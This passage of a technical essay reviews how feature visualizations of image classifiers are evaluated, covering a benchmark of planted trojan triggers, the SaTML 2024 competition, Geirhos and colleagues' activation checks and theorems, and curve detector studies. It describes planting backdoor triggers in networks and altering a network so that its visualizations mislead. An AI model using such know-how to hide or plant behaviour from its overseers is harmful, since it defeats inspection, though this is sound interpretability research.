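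No method reliably recovered the planted styles, which aren't objects, although the network had learned them very well. TABOR did best, with 27 per cent, and for these triggers Casper and colleagues had let it change the whole image instead of a small area. A method designed to produce one neat object is likely to miss a texture that covers the whole image. But the pictures may not be the only problem, because people might fail to match even a correct picture of elephant skin to the right option. Giving them the quiz with real examples of the planted style would test this.

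The quiz also asks a narrower question than "what does this unit respond to?" The cicada unit responds to forks but presumably still responds to cicadas, and an accurate picture of a cicada would get no credit. Methods that place a patch in photographs of other things are at least searching for an unexpected cause of the label. I think the narrower question explains much of the Fourier method's failure, but it can't explain all of it, because the CPPN pictures of the same output units did three times as well.

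### Hidden neurons and heatmaps

Pictures of hidden neurons helped less than pictures of output units when made with a CPPN, and did not help at all when made with Fourier waves. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to learn about a network's overall behaviour from certain internal neurons.

The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They ran ordinary validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time in the next-to-last layer, and picked the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target class most on average. A neuron that responds only to the smiley would output roughly zero for these photographs, so doubling its activation would have almost no effect. The procedure would therefore tend to miss the neuron a researcher would most want to see.

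Casper and colleagues also used the same network to test heatmaps, which several checks on visualizations rely on. They applied 16 heatmap methods to photographs containing a patch trigger and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Only six methods did better on average than a simple edge detector. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which VITAL uses to filter out irrelevant surroundings, was not among them. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

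### The 2024 competition

From September 2023 to March 2024, SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted a competition on the benchmark. Entrants had to beat the 49 per cent that all nine methods achieved together, using the same 12 triggers and a new survey of 100 people. A second challenge was to name four more natural-feature triggers that the organizers had kept secret.

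According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the entry by Yun and others came first in the survey and set a new record, followed by those of Moore and others, Nicolson, and Tagade and Rumbelow. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the four methods:

- RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and others) retrains an image generator to draw effective patches, penalizes patches that look like the target class, and compares the altered network's mistakes with those of a clean one.
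- FEUD (Moore and others) synthesizes a rough trigger, has CLIP describe it in words, and gives both to a diffusion model to draw a realistic version.
- TextCAVs (Nicolson) produces words instead of pictures.
- Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) optimizes the pixels directly with very little regularization, so as not to add sensible-looking content that the network never learned.

TextCAVs scores a concept c, such as "carrot", by how much the output for a class would rise if a layer's activations h moved towards that concept:

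S(c) = ∇a(h) · W t(c)

Here t(c) is CLIP's vector for the word, W is a matrix trained to map CLIP's vectors to the layer's activations, and ∇a(h) is the gradient of the class's output. Nicolson computed S for the altered network and for an ordinary ImageNet network, and ranked concepts by the difference in S.

Entrants knew which class each secret trigger produced, but had no list of options to choose from. Their guesses were as follows.

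| Method | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE (entered by Nguyen) | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

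The organizers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot". The wrong answers may still describe things that the units learned from ordinary photographs, since boxing gloves appear with punching bags and a barrel is shaped much like a drum.

Attractive pictures don't reliably lead to right answers. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic, but they came second in the survey and led to one wrong guess. Prototype Generation, which used the weakest regularization, came last in the survey but also identified three of the four secret triggers. TextCAVs identified all four without producing any pictures. Both entries with perfect scores compared the network with a clean copy, which nobody has for features a network learns in ordinary training.

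Tagade and Rumbelow also found that maximizing the output unit tended to bring out the strong natural features of a class and obscure the planted trigger. They switched to a different objective, which only partly solved the problem.

### Who chooses the test?

Casper argues more broadly for benchmarks of this kind in his essay series, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. Researchers who present a new interpretability method usually invent their own way of evaluating it, which lets them pick measures that make it look good. Four papers at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference, had "interpretability" in their titles, and in his view none tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. Judging results by whether they look sensible is worse still, since it rewards methods for explaining what is easy to explain. In his 2024 thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for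 Deep Neural Networks*, Casper blames slow progress on the lack of clear and consistent criteria.

This complaint applies to the benchmark as well as to the evaluations of MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS. The three highest-scoring single methods, RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE, all come from Casper and his collaborators, who designed the last two after seeing that RFLA-Perturb did best on the same 12 triggers. The competition partly answers the complaint, because outsiders entered it and nobody could tune a method to the secret triggers, though entrants could tune to the other 12, which were public.

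### How much a planted feature resembles a learned one

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a feature tends to create a strong association, so real faults may be harder to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) formalizes this, arguing that without further assumptions the distinction between a planted trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial, and proposing to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. The lack of a clear distinction supports the benchmark, because it means a planted fork is the same kind of thing as a learned one. But if planted features are unusually strong, recovering them may not show that a method can find weaker, natural ones.

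A trigger's strength doesn't seem to determine how easy it is to find, though. The style triggers worked almost every time but stayed hidden. Among the secret triggers, four of the five entrants named the chair, which worked in only 17.6 per cent of cases, while three named the potted plant, which worked in 40 per cent. Simplicity probably matters more. A fork is one familiar object with a one-word name, whereas a hidden unit may respond to fur on one side of a boundary, or to dogs only when they are on a leash.

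Choosing a feature from a list also seems much easier than describing it. People shown SNAFUE's pictures chose the right option for natural features 77 per cent of the time, but Nguyen, who used the same method without a list of options, named one of the four triggers. The difference is only suggestive because it relies on one entrant and four triggers.

Researchers also know what they trained the network on, but this may differ from what it learned. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two puzzles in which people had to recover the secret rule behind a small network's training labels, with no options to choose from. Solvers found the rule for an image classifier. For the other network, which classified pairs of numbers, they explained how it worked without finding the rule. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition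 Networks* (2025) compares recovered triggers, such as sunglasses and hats, with the planted object and its colour. Some recovered triggers differed slightly in colour from the original but still fooled the network 99.68 per cent of the time, and others were ones that the attacker had planted by accident, so it would be a mistake to mark either kind wrong.

Other recent work only partly extends the idea. *DISTIL* (2025) reconstructs triggers by steering a diffusion model towards images that the network assigns to one class rather than another. It also runs the method on networks with nothing planted in them, a control the earlier quiz lacked, and gets patterns without coherent structure. But it too works on output classes rather than hidden features. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does test hidden sparse autoencoder features, 1,000 for each combination of dataset and network, by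 asking GPT-5.6-Terra which of two images activates a feature more. This test can check the choice of image but not a description of the feature, because the correct description is unknown.

To bring known answers to hidden units, a researcher could plant the feature in the unit itself, by adding a term to the error that the network learns to reduce:

L(x, y) + μ · (h(x) − c · z(x))²

L is the usual classification error, h(x) is the activation of one chosen hidden neuron, and z(x) is 1 if the image contains the planted feature and 0 if not. The extra term trains the neuron to output c when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and μ sets the weight of this term. Before making any visualizations, the researcher would use new photographs, including some of things with a similar colour or shape, to check what the neuron had learned. The planted features could then vary in the ways that matter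 for the pictorial criteria: a fork, a fork only when it lies on a plate, wood grain, or a fork and an unrelated animal in the same neuron. If people who saw one crisp fork on a plain background described the first neuron correctly and the other three wrongly, that would show where the criteria stop being useful.

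## Does a clear image show what the unit does on natural images?

A visualization of a classifier's "cat" unit can look like a cat and activate the unit strongly, but through different neurons than photographs of cats do. A photograph might activate neurons in the middle of the network that respond to paws, whiskers and fur, which then raise the cat unit's activation. The visualization might raise it through neurons that hardly respond to photographs of cats. In that case, the visualization would be clear but wouldn't show how the network recognizes a cat in a photograph.

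Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check whether a visualization shows what a unit does on natural images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, they compare the activations that the visualization and photographs produce in every layer. They used output units because each one stands for a known class, so it is clear which photographs to compare.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

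The check on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) had five steps:

1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random, and make ten visualizations of each class's output unit with the method of Olah and colleagues.
2. Collect photographs from ImageNet's validation set and discard any that the network misclassifies.
3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in each of its 138 layers and sub-layers.
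4. In each layer, compute the Spearman correlation between the activations for two images. Do this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs that consist of a photograph and a visualization of its class.
5. Average the correlations for each kind of pair, and rescale them.

The Spearman correlation compares rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between neuron i's rank for one image and its rank for the other, and the layer has n neurons with no ties, then

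ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the neurons rank in the same order for both images, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because only the order counts, a visualization doesn't score badly just for activating every neuron ten times as strongly as a photograph does.

The rescaling puts the visualizations between two baselines:

s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

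Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, r_diff the average between photographs of different classes, and r_vis the average between visualizations and photographs of their class. With made-up values of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12 for some layer, s would be 0.1. A visualization of a cat scores 1 if it resembles photographs of cats as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

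The visualizations scored about 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features, but expect similarity in the middle and later layers. Olah and colleagues describe units in those layers that respond to parts of objects and more complex concepts. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion as the original score.

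The late rise is weak evidence for the visualizations. The algorithm raises the output unit's activation, so it has to produce late-layer activations associated with the class, however the earlier layers process the image.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail by recomputing the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is different enough to lower the accuracy of standard networks by 10 to 15 per cent. NINCO contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled one another much more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although the visualizations may simply be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

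### How much the check can establish

The result covers one network, one visualization method and ten output units. The researchers estimated that comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they sampled both the classes and the pairs. They say other networks might give different results.

The check may also overstate the difference because the correlation compares values position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions. Suppose a visualization has cats' eyes all over the image, while a photograph has two eyes near the middle. The same channels may respond to both, but mostly in different places, which lowers the correlation. The same-class baseline allows for some of this, since cats also appear in different places in different photographs, but it probably doesn't allow for an image full of eyes.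 Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show whether a visualization activates the wrong channels or the right channels in unusual places. Unusual places would matter much less to someone who wants to know what the unit detects.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that a trustworthy visualization must pass the check, but that passing is not enough. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which all the cows stand on grass. One unit responds to the grass and ignores the cows. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass, because the network processes it much as it processes the photographs, yet most viewers would conclude that the unit detects cows. Photographs that strongly activate a unit also pass, because they are photographs. If one of them shows a dog with a tennis ball, passing the check does not reveal whether the unit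 responds to the dog or the ball.

One reason for this gap is that the correlation counts all the neurons in a layer equally, whether or not the chosen unit depends on them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a study of methods that mark the important parts of an image, therefore measures the similarity of activations and uses a separate intervention to test what the network's computation depends on. A similar test for visualizations would set to zero the middle-layer channels that contribute most to the cat unit's activation for the visualization, then run photographs of cats through the network. If the cat unit's activation hardly fell, the visualization would be activating the unit through channels that the unit doesn't need for real cats.

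### Later methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on any new visualization method. *Feature Accentuation*, which presents a method for amplifying a feature in an existing photograph, reports the results as Pearson correlations averaged over all layers. Ordinary visualizations again scored low. The amplified photographs scored higher than real photographs of the class compared with one another, perhaps because amplification strengthens what members of a class have in common.

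This success comes partly from the design. The method starts with a photograph and penalizes changes to its early-layer activations, so the image is almost certain to resemble a photograph in those layers. But the effect of the penalty's weight λ suggests that the method does more than preserve the original photograph. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, and with no penalty, the network processed the images more like ordinary visualizations. Intermediate weights gave the best scores, and at those weights the image had already moved away from its starting photograph but remained close to the class as a whole.

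Görgün and colleagues made a narrower comparison, using only the next-to-last layer. They plotted the activations for photographs and visualizations of five dog breeds, with similar activations close together. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier visualizations were all in one spot, far from any photograph. Those from VITAL, their own method, were near the centres of the right clusters, which is expected because VITAL matches its images' activations to those of photographs. DeepInversion's images were also in the right clusters, but it was hard to recognize a dog in them, so an image can produce activations like a photograph's and still be hard to interpret.

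The layer-by-layer check would be a harder test for VITAL, because VITAL matches the values in each channel without regard to position. Its images could have the right values in the wrong places, which would lower the Spearman correlation.

### Why a maximum is not enough

Even a perfect search for the highest activation would leave most of a unit's behaviour open. Take two functions of a number x between 0 and 1:

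f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a method that finds only the extremes can't distinguish them. But at x = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is about 0.01, and f reaches half its maximum at x = 0.5, while g reaches half at about 0.97. If x measured how closely an image resembles the visualization, f would describe a unit that responds to rough likenesses, and g a unit that responds only to near copies.

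Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume the viewer receives the inputs that truly minimize and maximize a unit's activation, along with both activation values, which is more than real algorithms provide. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the activation for a new input.

A viewer who ignores the two inputs and always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general, because for any rule and any visualization, there is a network consistent with that visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

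The proof uses two functions. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. The other rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. At x = 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function has a flat stretch where many inputs tie for the minimum or maximum, but tilting it slightly would break the ties and barely change the gap. A neural network can reproduce either function exactly.

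A second theorem covers the easier task of predicting whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table shows what a viewer must know about a unit for its extremes to guarantee a good prediction.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can predict its activation exactly, or within a chosen error | Can predict whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
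| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| The network was trained to minimize average error | No | No |
| Its slope stays within a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
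| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A monotonic function either never falls or never rises as its inputs increase. A convex function never goes above the line segment joining any two points on its graph. Both f and g are monotonic and convex, so knowing that a unit has either property wouldn't tell a viewer which of the two it resembles. Knowing that the unit is convex helps a little, because the unavoidable error falls from half the range to at least a quarter.

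The entry for several inputs may seem surprising, because a weighted sum is so simple. Consider an image with just two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two units:

u = 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01

v = 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

Two units, u and v, each take a two-pixel image as input. Both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed, so their visualizations are identical. But when both pixels are white, u is 0.99 and v is 0.01, because u depends almost entirely on the first pixel and v on the second. Similarly, a visualization of a lawn mower on grass does not show whether the unit depends mainly on the mower or on the grass.

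A regularizer can sometimes supply the missing information. If the algorithm maximizes u − (x₁² + x₂²), it makes the first pixel about half as bright as white. With v in place of u, it leaves that pixel almost black, because the penalty stops the algorithm from brightening a pixel unless doing so raises the activation enough. Geirhos and colleagues mention this possibility for weighted sums, but it doesn't extend to units in general.

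### Guarantees and typical cases

The theorems show that misleading cases exist for every rule of interpretation, but not how often trained networks produce them. Geirhos and colleagues emphasize that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn. How often it does so depends on the data and the training algorithm, and they leave the question open. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

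The experiments in which people used visualizations to predict a unit's response better than chance are consistent with the theorems. People also rely on their own expectations. For example, they may expect a unit whose picture shows stripes to respond somewhat to less perfect stripes. Such expectations may be right for most trained units, as they would be for f, but wrong for units like g. A viewer can't tell from the picture which kind of unit it is. The experiments also mostly used photographs that produced responses near the extremes of the unit's range, where knowing the maximum and minimum helps most.

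Geirhos and colleagues looked for a way to tell which units are easier to interpret. If simple functions are easier to interpret, people should do better on units that behave more like weighted sums. For each of 84 units of Inception-V1, the researchers ran activation maximization from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps, which would be zero for a weighted sum. People had tended to find units with smaller angles at the start of the search easier to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). The correlation weakened when the researchers included later steps, and a second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with ease of interpretation. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

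The theorems give no reason to prefer photographs over synthesized images either. Two units can share the same ten most activating photographs and respond differently to everything else. Telling them apart requires information about the rest of their activation range, such as photographs that activate each unit moderately, weakly or not at all.

### Tuning a method until its images make sense

The essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems compares the tuning of visualization methods with a well-known problem in psychology. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide how to analyse their data before they see the results, while in an exploratory one they try different analyses to see what they find. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent analyses have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one.

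In this comparison, the network corresponds to the data, the visualization procedure to the analysis, and the image to the result. Researchers judge the image by whether it seems to make sense, rather than by a threshold for statistical significance. They rarely fix their procedure in advance, so their expectation that units detect things people can understand shapes the method.

This objection is stronger against general claims, such as that most units are interpretable, than against a claim about one unit, provided the researcher uses the same settings for every unit. A smoothing penalty can make all images look cleaner, but if one unit's image shows a curve and another's shows fur, that difference must come from the units. If the researcher picks the settings separately for each unit, the settings could also cause such differences. Even Geirhos and colleagues chose the number of steps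 for some images in one figure by what looked best, and they remark that there is no principled way to set it.

Researchers who tune visualizations for intelligibility can also still find things they didn't expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes curve detectors as unsurprising, since biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. High-low frequency detectors were more surprising. But the pattern they respond to is easy to understand once noticed, and the objection is mainly about patterns that people can't understand. The essay concludes that tuned visualizations bring out the most intelligible facet of what a unit does, which may be only part of it.

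### The case of the curve detectors

Researchers who rely on visualizations usually combine them with other evidence. The most thorough example is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of ten neurons in layer mixed3b of Inception-V1. The researchers raise much the same doubt that follows from the theorems, that a neuron might behave quite differently at moderate activations than at its peak. Many of their tests focus on neuron 379.

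They first generated visualizations, which all showed a curve, even with the diversity term. They then sampled photographs at random from every level of activation. The photographs that activated the neuron most had curves like the one in the visualization. Weaker activations came from flatter, tilted or otherwise imperfect curves, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values, measured before the network sets negative numbers to zero, came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees. The visualization alone could not have shown that the response falls off gradually as the curve gets worse.

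Many of the strongest photographs showed clocks, so neuron 379 might have been a clock detector. To find out, the researchers used the fact that the neuron's value before that cut-off is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer:

z = b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

Each product wᵢaᵢ is the exact contribution of one earlier neuron. An image was synthesized from these contributions for each photograph, and the one for the photograph of the clock showed the clock's curves. This test isn't independent of the first, because it also relies on feature visualization.

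Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves in the wrong direction and images without a curve. The labels matched the activations well when the neuron responded strongly. But the neuron is active for only about 11 per cent of inputs, and usually weakly. The researchers therefore weighted each activation level by how often it occurs and how high it is. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output.

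That leaves 45 per cent from images labelled as belonging to other groups. The researchers attribute this to noise and labelling errors, and the synthesized images revealed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none. He had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and no longer trusted his eyes. The explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence for weak activations again depends partly on feature visualization.

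The remaining tests changed the images directly. When the researchers rotated photographs, each neuron's response peaked at its preferred angle, and as one neuron's response faded, another's grew. They also drew curves with different angles and radii. The drawings that activated neuron 379 most, by up to 24 standard deviations above its average, were similar in angle and curvature to its visualization. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference. Drawn corners activated the neuron less than curves did, and its response grew as the corners became rounder.

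In the drawings, though, changes in angle or radius that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The unit's overall pattern of responses matches the visualization, but predictions for individual images can still be badly wrong.

Drawings can also mislead. In drawings, neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looked like a curve detector that also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers' main argument for using several kinds of test is that each caught something another had missed.

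A sequel, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, and rebuilt the algorithm as an artificial network. This strongly supports the original interpretation because the evidence comes from how the network computes the response, not only from which images produce it.

Curve detectors are a favourable case, however. Cammarata and colleagues chose them partly because curves are easy to draw and because few layers separate them from the image. No one can draw dogs of every breed from every angle with comparable control. The work also took months instead of the expected week, which would make it hard to repeat for each of GoogLeNet's thousands of channels.

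### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualizations for exploration, not confirmation, and always to look at dataset examples as well. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar view in medicine. It visualizes what a network has learned about tissue and cancer types, but describes the images as conceptual representations that depend on the model and dataset, not as faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

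Exploring visualizations is useful because it can raise questions that might not otherwise occur to anyone. For example, visualizations of curve detectors have small lines at right angles to the curve, a pattern called combing. Nobody has settled whether these lines reflect the spokes of wheels or the marks on a clock face, help the network detect fur, or are a side effect of how it computes curves.

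A confirmatory test has to be able to prove the hypothesis wrong. For neuron 379, it could go as follows:

1. Fix the visualization settings, make images from several seeds, and write down the hypothesis ("curves at this angle") and its strongest rival ("clocks").
2. Write down a prediction on which they differ. If the neuron detects curves, a plate should activate it more than a square clock.
3. Collect new photographs that played no part in forming the hypothesis, from the whole range of activations and not just the top.
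4. Have someone who can't see the activations label the photographs.
5. Compare the labels with the activations, and report the photographs that don't fit along with those that do.

The visualization is used only in the first step, to suggest a hypothesis. That hypothesis can be right even if the image is blurred, repetitive or physically impossible. It can also be wrong when the image is beautiful, and testing the unit on the plate and the square clock would reveal the error.
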